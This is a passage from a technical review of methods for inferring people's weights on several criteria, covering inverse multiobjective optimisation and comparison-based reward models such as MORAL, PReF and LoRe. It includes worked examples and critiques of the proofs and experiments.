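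θ can be wrong even when the fit is good. Dong and Zeng also prove that the estimate of θ converges to the true value, but the proof assumes that the decisions contain no noise and that the problem is identifiable. They call a problem identifiable if no other θ gives an efficient set that contains the true efficient set. The thermostat example does not meet this condition. With five evenly spaced weights on the list, a t of 28 would fit the four households exactly as well as 22.

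Dong and Zeng prove that each person's estimated weights converge to the true ones under all these conditions and one more, which they call bijectivity. It requires that different weights lead to different decisions and that almost every set of weights has a single best decision. The triangle fails the first requirement because everyone who gives x₁ a weight between 1/7 and 6/7 chooses O, so their weights can't be inferred exactly from that choice.

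The proof requires noise-free data because the true θ then has zero loss, and identifiability ensures that every other θ has a positive loss. With noise, the true θ also has a positive loss, and another θ may have a lower one, perhaps because its efficient set extends further and passes closer to stray decisions. The theorems therefore do not show whether the method recovers anyone's weights from noisy decisions, and the evidence on that comes from simulations.

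### Tests with two quadratic criteria

In all of the experiments, Dong and Zeng simulated the decision makers. Each one made the best decision for a randomly or evenly chosen set of weights, and the researchers then added noise. One group of tests used the criteria

f₁ = ½x₁² + x₂² + 3x₁ + x₂ and f₂ = x₁² + ½x₂² − 6x₁ − 5x₂,

with neither variable below zero, 3x₁ − x₂ at most 6, and x₂ at most 3.

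They first treated the limits of 6 and 3 as unknown. The average error in the estimated limits fell from 1.50 with 5 decisions and 6 weights to 0.11 with 150 decisions and 41 weights. With 6 weights, the error was still 0.51 after 150 decisions, so extra data could not make up for using so few weights.

They then treated the four linear coefficients as unknown and added noise of up to 0.25 in either direction to each variable. They fitted the model to between 50 and 50,000 decisions and tested it on 100,000 new ones. The table gives the average squared distance over ten repetitions. For comparison, the true coefficients gave 0.0227.

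| Weights listed (K) | N = 50 | N = 500 | N = 5,000 | N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 11 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 21 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 41 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

With 41 weights, the coefficients estimated from 500 decisions scored very close to the true coefficients. The true coefficients' score is only about half the average squared size of the noise (0.042), because noise that moves a decision along the efficient set looks the same as a different weight.

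The estimated coefficients were further off. In one run with 50,000 decisions and 21 weights, the estimates for f₁ were 1.83 and 0.0005, compared with true values of 3 and 1. For f₂ they were −5.64 and −4.72, compared with −6 and −5. Dong and Zeng note that this problem is not identifiable and that the fitted efficient set almost coincided with the true one.

These errors matter, however, if the goal is to recover the weights. The simulated people's weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the recovered weights were also spread roughly evenly, except at the two ends. But individual weights had shifted. A person whose true weight on f₁ is 0.75 chooses x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.29, but under the fitted criteria, a weight of about 0.89 leads to that choice. The method can therefore recover a plausible spread of weights while overstating how much particular people care about a criterion, because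 the fitted criterion differs from the true one.

Dong and Zeng attribute the results at the ends of the range to the constraints. Since neither variable can go below zero, everyone who gives f₁ a weight above 5/6 makes the same decision, (0, 0), so no method could distinguish between these people using only their decisions. They call this an essential challenge for learning several criteria in practice.

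### Tests on investors and traffic

The portfolio experiment recovered the weights much more accurately. Using data from real companies, it simulated investors who divided their money among eight stocks, weighing expected return against risk, measured as the variance of the portfolio's return. The analyst knew the variances and covariances of all eight stocks and the expected returns of three, and estimated the other five expected returns, which ranged from 8 to 18 per cent. Dong and Zeng imagine a firm that notices a rival's customers earning more and wants to infer the rival's forecasts from those customers' portfolios.

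The investors' weights on return followed a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the combined error in the estimated returns, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Weights listed (K) | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0337 | 0.0513 | 0.0194 |
| 21 | 0.0164 | 0.0154 | 0.0043 |
| 41 | 0.0220 | 0.0054 | 0.0016 |
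| 81 | 0.0215 | 0.0028 | 0.0008 |

With 10,000 investors and 41 weights, the recovered weights had a mean of 0.5012 and a standard deviation of 0.1013. The estimated returns were also accurate, with a combined error of 0.16 percentage points. Expected return is linear, so it is not strongly convex and the convergence theorems do not strictly apply. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the method works beyond the cases the theorems cover.

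But the only noise in this test came from Dong and Zeng rounding each stock's share of the portfolio to the nearest thousandth. Real investors make far larger errors. They also have different forecasts, whereas the simulated investors all agreed on the expected returns. If two real investors gave return the same weight but had different forecasts, the model could account for their different portfolios only as a difference in weights or as noise. The test shows that the method can recover a spread of weights when the model is right and the decisions are nearly exact, but raters' judgements are unlikely to meet either condition.

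The analyst also knew much more here than in the quadratic test. The analyst knew the full risk criterion and three of the eight returns, so changes in the weights could less easily offset changes in the criteria during fitting. The constraints also caused less bunching at the ends of the range, because few investors had weights near 0 or 1.

Dong and Zeng also used the method to infer constraints on a small road network with six junctions. The criteria were congestion and emissions, and the unknowns were the numbers of vehicles per hour travelling between two pairs of places. The true values were 2,500 and 3,500. The method estimated 2,289 and 3,577 from ten records of traffic flow rounded to the nearest ten vehicles, using a list of 81 weights. The overall error was 5 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a list of six weights.

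### Learning from one decision at a time

The original method needs all the decisions before it starts. Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning*, developed a version that updates the estimate after each decision. When the decision y_t arrives, the new estimate is the θ that minimises

½‖θ − θ_t‖² + η_t · l_K(y_t, θ).

The squared term keeps the new estimate close to the old one, and the loss pulls it towards values that explain the latest decision. The learning rate η_t balances the two and shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so later decisions change the estimate less.

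Each update solves K problems, one for each weight on the list, and keeps the best solution. A faster variant first uses the current θ to decide which weight fits the new decision, then solves only the problem for that weight. This works because a single update rarely changes θ enough to change which weight fits.

Dong and Zeng measure the online method's performance by its regret, which is the total loss over T decisions minus the total loss of the best fixed θ chosen with hindsight. They prove that the regret grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per decision approaches zero. However, the proof covers only the exact loss, which usually cannot be computed, and they ran a version with sampled weights instead. The proof also requires efficient sets to change in a regular way as θ changes.

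They repeated the quadratic and portfolio tests with 1,000 decisions each. For the quadratic problem they doubled the noise, to 0.5 in either direction, and the estimated efficient set again almost coincided with the true one. But they also made this task easier by restricting the unknown coefficients to ranges of 1 to 6 and −6 to −1, compared with −10 to 10 in the earlier test. In the portfolio test with 41 weights, the online version's error in the expected returns was 0.0091, compared with 0.0054 for the original method with the same number of investors and weights.

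### Guarding against unrepresentative data

A few odd decisions can distort a fit, especially in a small sample. Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, address this by fitting the model to the worst case among all distributions of decisions close to the observed one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the decisions must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a limit of 0.1 degrees for the four households, the worst case could involve moving every thermostat by 0.1 degrees, or moving only one by 0.4 degrees.

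There are infinitely many such distributions, so the algorithm builds up the worst case in stages. It fits the model against a finite list of altered decisions, finds the alteration that most worsens the current fit, adds it to the list and fits again. Dong and Zeng prove that this process reaches a solution as close to optimal as the user requires in finitely many rounds. They also prove that the estimate's worst-case expected loss approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√N, under conditions similar to those for the original method.

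A few outliers in the data are less likely to make a robust estimate fit new decisions poorly, but this guarantee does not extend to the weights. The user still has to choose how far the worst case may depart from the data.

### Recovering criteria when the weights are known

Finding the criteria is much easier if each person's weights are known. At an efficient choice without binding constraints, some weighted sum of the criteria has a slope of zero in every direction. In *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, Gebken and Peitz (2019) write each unknown criterion as a combination of simple functions, such as x and x², and use this condition to solve for the coefficients.

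Suppose three households with weights of 0, 1/2 and 1 on warmth choose 16, 19 and 22 degrees. Write the bill criterion as c₁x + c₂x² and the warmth criterion as d₁x + d₂x². Their slopes are c₁ + 2c₂x and d₁ + 2d₂x, so the three choices give the equations

c₁ + 32c₂ = 0,
½(c₁ + 38c₂) + ½(d₁ + 38d₂) = 0,
d₁ + 44d₂ = 0.

The solution is c₁ = −32c₂, d₁ = −44d₂ and c₂ = d₂. Up to a common multiplier, the criteria are x² − 32x and x² − 44x, which differ from (x − 16)² and (x − 22)² only by constants. Unlike in the earlier example, the analyst did not have to assume that the bill criterion was best at 16 degrees. But the slope is zero at both a best and a worst choice, so the multiplier could also be negative, which would make these settings the households' worst choices.

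The equations are linear in the coefficients whatever simple functions are used, and the method does not require convex criteria. If there are more equations than unknowns and the data are noisy, there is usually no exact solution. Gebken and Peitz then use singular value decomposition to find the coefficients that come closest to satisfying all the equations. They fix the overall size of the coefficients to rule out setting them all to zero.

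The criteria that best fit the data may still be useless. In one example, Gebken and Peitz gave the method noisy solutions to a problem with two criteria, the squared distance from a fixed point and the expected squared distance from a random one. The best-fitting criteria did not depend on one of the two decision variables. By combining several near-solutions, Gebken and Peitz found criteria whose coefficients were within about 0.03 of the true ones. However, they already knew the true coefficients, and they left an automatic way of choosing among the near-solutions to future work. In another example, the fitted criteria reproduced three line segments of efficient choices almost perfectly but added a fourth segment that was not in the data.

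Gebken and Peitz knew the weights because their decisions came from computer models. In one example, they wanted a faster substitute for a simulation of fluid flowing around a rotating cylinder. They ran an optimiser on the simulation with a series of chosen weights and fitted two simple criteria to 19 of the resulting solutions. An analyst studying people's decisions would first have to ask them for their weights, which many people struggle to state.

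## What a comparison reveals about weights, and what a best choice reveals

The inverse methods use people's choices from all the available options, while raters choose between only two outputs. The difference is clearest if we first assume that people add up weighted scores without error.

### How each answer narrows the weights

A patient who picks B from the chatbot's four answers about a drug must have a weight on accuracy, w, between 3/7 and 4/7. This choice is equivalent to preferring B to each of A, C and D in three separate comparisons. Preferring B to A sets the upper limit on w, and preferring B to C sets the lower limit. Preferring B to D doesn't narrow the range further.

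Suppose a developer instead shows the patient three pairs, and the patient prefers B to A, B to C and A to D. The first two comparisons give the same range as before. The patient would prefer A to D only if w is above 1/2, so the range shrinks to between 1/2 and 4/7, half its previous width. The choice from all four answers could not have shown that w is above 1/2, because it doesn't show how the patient ranks the three rejected answers.

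| Comparison | Range of w in which the first answer wins |
|---|---|
| A over B | above 4/7 |
| A over C | above 1/2 |
| A over D | above 1/2 |
| D over C | above 1/2 |
| B over C | above 3/7 |
| B over D | above 1/3 |

A complete ranking of the four answers would place w in one of five ranges, while a best choice can only place it in one of three. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) found that rankings produced more accurate models of people's preferences than pairwise comparisons did, and that people preferred giving rankings.

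Comparisons can also be redundant. Three of the pairs in the table switch at w = 1/2, so a developer who asked about all three would learn no more than from one of them. In general, a preference for x over y implies that

w · (x − y) ≥ 0,

where w is now the full list of weights, and x and y are the two options' lists of marks. With three criteria, the possible weights form a triangle, and each comparison cuts it along a straight line and discards one side. A best choice from m options makes up to m − 1 such cuts at once.

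One comparison can at best halve the range of possible weights, but a developer who could construct suitable pairs could halve it again with each new question, so ten answers would locate w to within a thousandth. In *Packing Linear Programs and Fractional Knapsack using Comparison Oracles*, Barat, Barman and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to a seller who wants to know how much a buyer values each of n divisible goods. The seller names two lists of prices and learns only which of the buyer's two best purchases would be larger, not what either purchase would contain.

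Their algorithm recovers all the values, up to a common multiplier, using on the order of n log(1/δ) + B² questions, where B is the buyer's budget and every value is a multiple of δ. They also prove that any method needs at least on the order of n log(1/δ) questions. The result shows that comparisons can replace observed best choices, but the seller has two advantages over most developers. The buyer answers without error, and the seller can set any prices up to a fixed maximum. A developer can choose which outputs to show a rater, but cannot easily produce an output with exactly the marks that would make the next question most useful.

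### Pairs that reveal nothing

If one answer is better on every criterion, a preference for it reveals nothing about the weights. For example, B beats an answer with marks of 5 and 5 by exactly one point for every w from 0 to 1, so preferring B is consistent with all of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often the patient makes mistakes is also uninformative in this case, because they would pick B 73 per cent of the time whatever the value of w.

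With other marks, a developer can learn a little about w from how often the patient picks B. B's lead over an answer with marks of 5 and 2 is 4 − 3w, so the patient would pick B 98 per cent of the time if only plainness mattered and 73 per cent if only accuracy did. To use this difference, the developer would need to count how often raters chose the answer that was worse on both counts.

Such pairs can still be useful for other purposes, such as checking whether raters are paying attention. Zintgraf and colleagues use a model that does not assume people value options by a weighted sum, and they propose adding artificial comparisons to build in the assumption that more of each criterion is better. But if most of a developer's pairs contain a good answer and a bad one, a reward model could predict the raters' verdicts very well and still have the wrong weights.

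### When a best choice reveals more

A best choice is most informative when the options vary continuously. In the thermostat example, where 22 degrees is the comfortable temperature, a household that puts weight w on warmth does best at 16 + 6w degrees. If it chooses 19 degrees, w is exactly 1/2. A preference for 20 degrees over 18 shows only that w is above 1/2, and a further preference for 20 over 21 narrows w to between 1/2 and 3/4.

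The first observation is exact because it gives an equation for w, of the kind Gebken and Peitz solve. A comparison gives an equation only if the person considers the two options equally good.

In linear problems, a best choice usually gives a range of possible weights, as it did for beam 2 in the radiotherapy example. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that when the best decision is at a corner of the set of options, the objectives that make it optimal form a cone with the same number of dimensions as the objective itself. The cone depends only on the corner, so observing the same decision again does not shrink it. Requiring non-negative weights can sometimes reduce the cone to a single set of weights. To learn more from observation, the analyst has to observe a choice from different options.

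But repeating a comparison can help if the answers contain random error. A patient with w = 0.7 who never made mistakes would always choose A over B, which would show only that w is above 4/7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same patient chooses A 71 per cent of the time, so a developer with enough repeated answers could infer that A scores 0.9 points higher than B and calculate that w is 0.7. This calculation works only if the errors follow the model and the developer knows how random the answers are.

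### Which premises of the inverse method carry over

Dong and Zeng assume that the analyst knows the form of the options and criteria, that people's decisions are efficient apart from noise, and that the problem is convex. The radiotherapy studies also assume that the analyst can measure every criterion. Inferring weights from comparisons does not require all of these assumptions, but it does require measurements of every criterion, which raters' data usually lack.

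Each comparison record contains both outputs, so the analyst knows which options the person chose between. A best choice is harder to interpret because the person may not have seen every option. If the patient picked B without seeing A, an analyst who thought the patient had seen all four answers would wrongly conclude that w was below 4/7.

A comparison also does not require either option to be efficient. Suppose a rater sees one answer with marks of 5 and 1 and another with marks of 1 and 4. B beats both on every criterion, but a preference for the first still shows that w is above 3/7, as a preference for B over C would. This is an advantage for reward learning because a chatbot in training may produce many poor answers.

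Some work on inverse optimisation also does not require the observed decisions to be efficient. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) looks for weights whose best solution beats the observed action on every component, rather than weights that reproduce the action. This makes sense for finding better decisions, which is a different goal from inferring what the person wanted.

Comparisons do not require convexity either. The inverse method does, because no weights make an unsupported option such as D the best choice. A preference for D over C, though, is consistent with any w above 1/2. But preferring D to both B and C still contradicts the weighted sum.

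The last premise is harder to drop. To turn a preference for A over B into a condition on w, the developer must know that A has three more marks for accuracy and four fewer for plainness. Researchers who infer weights from comparisons often begin with criteria they can already score. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, for example, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) infer a user's weights on known criteria from error-free comparisons. Developers who use raters' comparisons of text must either obtain the scores separately or infer the criteria along with the weights.

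### MORAL: updating a distribution over weights

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) obtains its criteria from demonstrations. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit a separate reward function to each expert's behaviour. Each reward function serves as one criterion, and the developer can add others by hand. An expert then compares pairs of behaviours, and the method infers from these comparisons how much weight each criterion should get.

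The method keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which starts out uniform over all non-negative weight vectors of length at most one. After each comparison, the method multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the Bradley–Terry probability of the expert's answer under that vector, then rescales the results. The system then trains for a while on the weighted sum, using the distribution's average weights, before the expert gets the next question.

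In the chatbot example, suppose the patient's w is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the patient prefers A to B.

| w | Probability before | Probability of preferring A to B | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The average w rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, which is enough to make A the best answer instead of B. Every value of w remains possible, because the patient might have made a mistake.

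Peschl and colleagues also select which pair to ask about. For each possible pair, they calculate how much of the distribution each choice would remove, and they score the pair by the smaller amount. Before the patient's first choice, the pair A and C would score 0.5, A and B would score 0.41, and B paired with the answer marked 5 and 5 would score only 0.27. The rule therefore tends to avoid pairs in which one answer is better on everything. But two answers with identical marks would also score 0.5, the highest possible score, even though comparing them would be useless.

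Peschl and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that could rescue six people from a burning building or spend time using a fire extinguisher. The simulated expert always preferred rescuing more people, and considered the time spent on the fire only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the agent rescued 5.8 people on average and spent 40 time steps on the fire. An agent trained with a single reward model fitted to 1,000 comparisons rescued 5.6 but spent only 12 steps on the fire. Much of the method's advantage came from already having suitable criteria, because the researchers had given it demonstrations of rescues and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

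Non-negative weights cannot reverse a preference that all the criteria share. In another test, two simulated experts demonstrated different tasks, but both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then gave 25 comparisons that always favoured the behaviour that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both criteria favoured keeping vases intact. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious raters, but it would equally prevent a well-meaning rater from correcting a mistake that all the demonstrators shared.

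The method was fairly sensitive to noise. When the researchers replaced a randomly selected 10 per cent of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the simulated expert's priorities. Still, carefully chosen questions with 30 per cent random answers gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with no noise. All the comparisons came from fixed rules rather than people.

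The distribution in MORAL represents uncertainty about one expert's weights, unlike the spread of weights that Dong and Zeng estimate. If two raters with w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 took turns answering, the distribution would narrow around a single compromise between them.

### Cherukuri and Lala: recovering a range of weights

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) aim to recover a range of acceptable weights, along with the criteria themselves. They represent the range as a cone of weight vectors, since only the weights' relative sizes matter. According to their main theorem, for d criteria, on the order of d log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons are enough to estimate the cone to within an angle of ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

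The proof establishes much less than this suggests. It requires the criteria to be known already, because its input for each pair is the difference between the two options' scores on every criterion. Finding the weights then takes the same logistic regression used to fit a reward model with fixed features. The regression produces a single list of weights, and the proof assumes that one true list generated the answers.

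The stated number of comparisons does not follow from the proof either. The proof bounds the error in the weights by the square root of the error in the regression's average loss, so estimating the weights to within ε requires getting the loss to within about ε². By the proof's formula, this takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε⁴. Standard theory for logistic regression gives 1/ε² under suitable conditions, so the claimed rate is plausible for a single list of weights.

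To get from one list to a cone, Cherukuri and Lala propose repeating the regression on subsets of the data that cover the cone's extreme directions. They do not explain how to find such subsets without already knowing which answers came from which weights. Their definition of success also makes the task too easy. It requires that

for every w in the estimated cone, some w′ in the true cone lies within an angle of ε.

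Suppose patients' weights on accuracy range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the method returns only 0.5. Every estimated weight is in the true range, so the method passes with no error, even though it has missed everyone at either end. To ensure that a passing method has found the whole range, the definition would also have to require every true weight to be close to an estimated one.

The experiments do not fill this gap. In a simulated thermostat problem, the true weights were 0.3 on saving energy and 0.7 on comfort, and the method's average estimates were 0.23 and 0.77. Across ten runs comparing it with other methods, its total error in the weights averaged 0.136, compared with 0.139 for a plain logistic regression. Cherukuri and Lala emphasise that their method also produced a variety of policies, while the regression produced only one. That variety came from refitting the regression to random resamples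 of answers generated by a single set of weights, so it reflects sampling error rather than differences in what people want.

### Letting raters answer "incomparable"

The methods above assume that raters can always combine conflicting criteria into one judgement. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Raters can give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. Developers have often discarded pairs when the rater could not choose. Drago and colleagues argue that a rater's inability to choose can show where criteria conflict, although it may also result from an unclear question.

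In their model, each option has a separate value on each of d criteria. The developer decides the number d in advance but has to learn the values. Let δ be the list of differences between the first option's values and the second's, and let δ̄ be their average. Each answer gets a score:

- first better: ½ Σδᵢ
- second better: −½ Σδᵢ
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ √(Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)²) + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. α and β represent the rater's general tendency to answer "equally good" or "incomparable", and γ determines how strongly conflict between the criteria leads to "incomparable". With one criterion and only the first two answers available, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

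Suppose a patient's values for accuracy and plainness equal the pharmacologist's marks, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Pair | δ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and an answer marked 2 and 2 | (4, 4) | 94% | under 1% | 5% | 2% |
| B and A | (−3, 4) | 10% | 4% | 16% | 70% |
| A and C | (7, −7) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 97% |

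The patient can still trade one criterion off against another. If the first answer were ten marks better on one criterion and one mark worse on the other, the patient would prefer it 64 per cent of the time.

The model has no separate weights. If a criterion matters more to the rater, its differences in δ are larger, so the developer learns the criteria and their importance together. An answer of "incomparable" for A and C is evidence that they differ in opposite directions on at least two criteria, but it doesn't show which answer the patient would choose if forced to pick one. MORAL starts with criteria and uses comparisons to find the weights, whereas Drago and colleagues use comparisons mainly to find the criteria. But with three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of criteria would fit the answers equally well.

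The formula also works best with few criteria. It measures how unequal the differences are, not whether they have opposite signs, so it registers a conflict even when one option is much better on one criterion and equal on the rest. With two or three criteria, a suitable γ still makes a rater more likely to prefer that option than to call the pair incomparable. Drago and colleagues show that with four or more criteria, no γ can do this and also make "incomparable" the most likely answer whenever there is a severe conflict.

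### Why the fitting problem is not convex

When a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. Drago and colleagues prove that no reasonable model with their four answers has a loss convex in δ. They call a model reasonable if its most likely answer is "equally good" when there is no difference between the options, "incomparable" when the criteria conflict severely, and a clear preference when one option is far better on every criterion.

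For pairs with differences of (x, −x), the probability of "incomparable" in the example above is 17 per cent at x = 0 and 97 per cent at x = 7 and x = −7. The loss for that answer, the negative logarithm of its probability, is therefore 1.74 at x = 0 and 0.03 at x = 7 and x = −7. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, so this loss is not convex in x.

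The general proof supposes that the losses for all four answers are convex along this line, and derives a contradiction:

1. A convex function that approaches finite limits in both directions must be constant. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers at both extremes, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss approaches finite limits. Its probability must therefore be some constant p.
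2. At x = 0, "equally good" must be likelier than p, so p is below 1/2.
3. The probability of "equally good" must approach zero at both extremes. If its loss approached a finite limit at either one, convexity would make the answer at least as likely there as at x = 0, and so likelier than "incomparable".
4. At each extreme, the two clear preferences therefore share the remaining probability, 1 − p. Each must be less likely than p, so each must have a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses also approach finite limits, so their probabilities must be constant too.
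5. If those three probabilities are constant, the probability of "equally good" is also constant. Since it approaches zero at the extremes, it must be zero everywhere, including at x = 0, where it should be the likeliest answer.

An algorithm fitting such a model may therefore stop at a local optimum. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, but part of their bound grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink as the data increase. With two criteria, they can find the global optimum by dividing the problem into a finite number of convex ones and taking the best solution, but they have no efficient method for three criteria.

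The problem may be less serious in practice. In the thesis *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi developed an earlier version of the model and fitted it ten times to 44,850 simulated comparisons with three criteria. The final losses ranged only from 5,201.8 to 5,204.7. Bianconi tried a convex alternative, in which "incomparable" gets a constant score and "equally good" is not an option. It fitted answers from the original model far worse, because a constant score cannot distinguish a pair with conflicting criteria from a pair with hardly any difference.

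## Reward models that give each rater separate weights

Some methods use many raters' comparisons to learn shared criteria and each rater's weights together, unlike MORAL and Drago and colleagues' model. Within reward learning, these methods are the most similar to Dong and Zeng's, because they also assume that people differ only in their weights.

### Shared features and separate weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write rater u's reward for an output y to a prompt x as

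r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y),

where φ is the network's list of K features, as in a standard reward model, and w_u is the rater's own list of K weights instead of one list for everyone. If the features happened to be the pharmacologist's marks, a patient with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give answer A a score of 6.9, as before. Here, though, nobody supplies the marks. The developer chooses K, and training has to find the features and the weights together by minimising the average of

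−log σ(w_u · [φ(x, preferred output) − φ(x, rejected output)])

over all the raters' comparisons. The only extra information this requires is an anonymous label showing who gave each answer.

Two other groups proposed almost the same model at about the same time: Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, who call their version PReF. A later variant, from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, splits each rater's weights into a shared part and an individual departure from it:

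w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for everyone, so the researchers can measure how much the individual part contributes.

LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. The other methods allow negative weights, which matter when people disagree about whether something is good. If the only feature is length, and some raters like long answers while others like short ones, a model with non-negative weights needs a second feature that rises as answers get shorter. Eldagla and colleagues saw this with simulated raters. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51 per cent of the raters' choices and their own method predicted 89 per cent. With two features, LoRe also reached 89 per cent.

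If a feature has a positive weight for some raters and a negative weight for others, the features no longer define one set of efficient outputs for the whole group. For example, if raters disagree about whether length is good, an output that scores at least as high as another on every feature may still be worse for some of them.

The training problem is not convex, because the loss depends on the product of unknown weights and unknown features. PReF therefore starts training from a few patterns that roughly reproduce a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of outputs. It finds these patterns by singular value decomposition. This requires many raters to judge the same pairs, which seldom happens. Raters do not overlap like this in PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on conversations with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add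 simulated answers before they could use the dataset.

### Fitting a new rater's weights

Once training has fixed the features, a new rater adds only K unknown weights. The developer collects some comparisons from that person and minimises the same loss over w_u alone. Unlike the training problem, this is a convex logistic regression.

A handful of comparisons can still give a poor estimate. Suppose the features are the pharmacologist's marks and the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. A patient whose true w is 0.7 compares A with B once and picks A. The probability of that answer, σ(7w − 4), rises with w, so the best fit is w = 1. The patient had a 29 per cent chance of picking B, which would have made the best fit 0. If the patient answers three times and picks A twice, the best fit solves σ(7w − 4) = 2/3, which gives w ≈ 0.67, much closer to the true value.

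Penalties make the estimates less extreme. PReF penalises large weights, and reward basis decomposition penalises departures from the shared weights. If the shared w is 0.5 and the penalty is ten times the squared departure, a single choice of A gives an estimate of 0.64, compared with 1 without the penalty.

Barreto and colleagues measured how many comparisons a new rater has to make. They used UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs of responses, with simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties, such as length or the proportion of adverbs. They trained a model with 32 features on the answers of 60 raters, without giving it the 13 properties, and then fitted weights for 500 new raters.

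| Comparisons from each new rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted correctly | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

A single reward model for everyone was 62.6 per cent accurate. It therefore predicted a new rater's choices better when that rater had answered five comparisons or fewer. These raters never made mistakes, so real people would probably have to answer more questions.

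Choosing questions well reduces the number needed. PReF looks for the pair whose predicted result is most uncertain given the rater's earlier answers, then steers a language model towards two outputs that differ in the required way. This partly avoids the difficulty of producing outputs with exactly the right marks. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and they recommend 10 to 20 questions per person.

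In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) avoid fitting new weights. Their network turns each of a rater's comparisons into a rough estimate, with a variance, of the rater's position in a space of preferences. It then combines the estimates, giving more influence to those with less variance. In one dimension, estimates of 0.4 and 0.8 with variances of 0.01 and 0.04 would combine to 0.48. The weight on each feature depends on how close the rater's distribution is to a distribution the model has learned for that feature. This takes 0.6 milliseconds per rater, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that fit weights by gradient descent.

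Their training loss also moves a prediction towards one half when some features favour one response in a pair and others favour the other. For a patient who weighs accuracy and plainness equally, the Bradley–Terry model gives B a 62 per cent chance of beating A, while the adjusted formula gives 55 per cent. Lee and colleagues describe this as allowing for uncertainty. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. But the adjustment depends on how unequal the feature differences are, much like the "incomparable" score in Drago and colleagues' model, so it would be the same even if the developer knew exactly that the patient's weights were equal.

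Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the training loss and the expected loss across the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as m grows. If only n grows, it levels off above zero, because more answers from the same people don't provide information about what everyone else wants. For a developer with a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater. This is a reason to recruit widely, but it isn't a complete plan for collecting data, because one answer per person gives very little information about that person's weights.

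### How much separate weights improve prediction

The table compares predictions for raters who took no part in training. PersonalLLM is a set of prompts and responses with scores from ten existing reward models, and Bose and colleagues simulated raters by weighting those scores differently for each one. The Reddit data contain real people's comparisons of summaries. Community Alignment contains comparisons from 15,000 people in five countries.

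| Study | Data | Raters in training / new raters | Comparisons from each new rater | Shared model | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | UltraFeedback, simulated raters | 60 / 500 | 10 | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, simulated raters | 1,000 / 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries, real raters | 20 / 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
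| Bose and colleagues | PRISM, real raters | 643 / 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment, real raters | 140 / 60 | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Barreto and colleagues built their simulated raters by weighting shared features, so the gains with those raters show that the method works when its main assumption is true. They also found that the features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. When they fitted separate weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, accuracy was 62.9 per cent, hardly better than the shared model's.

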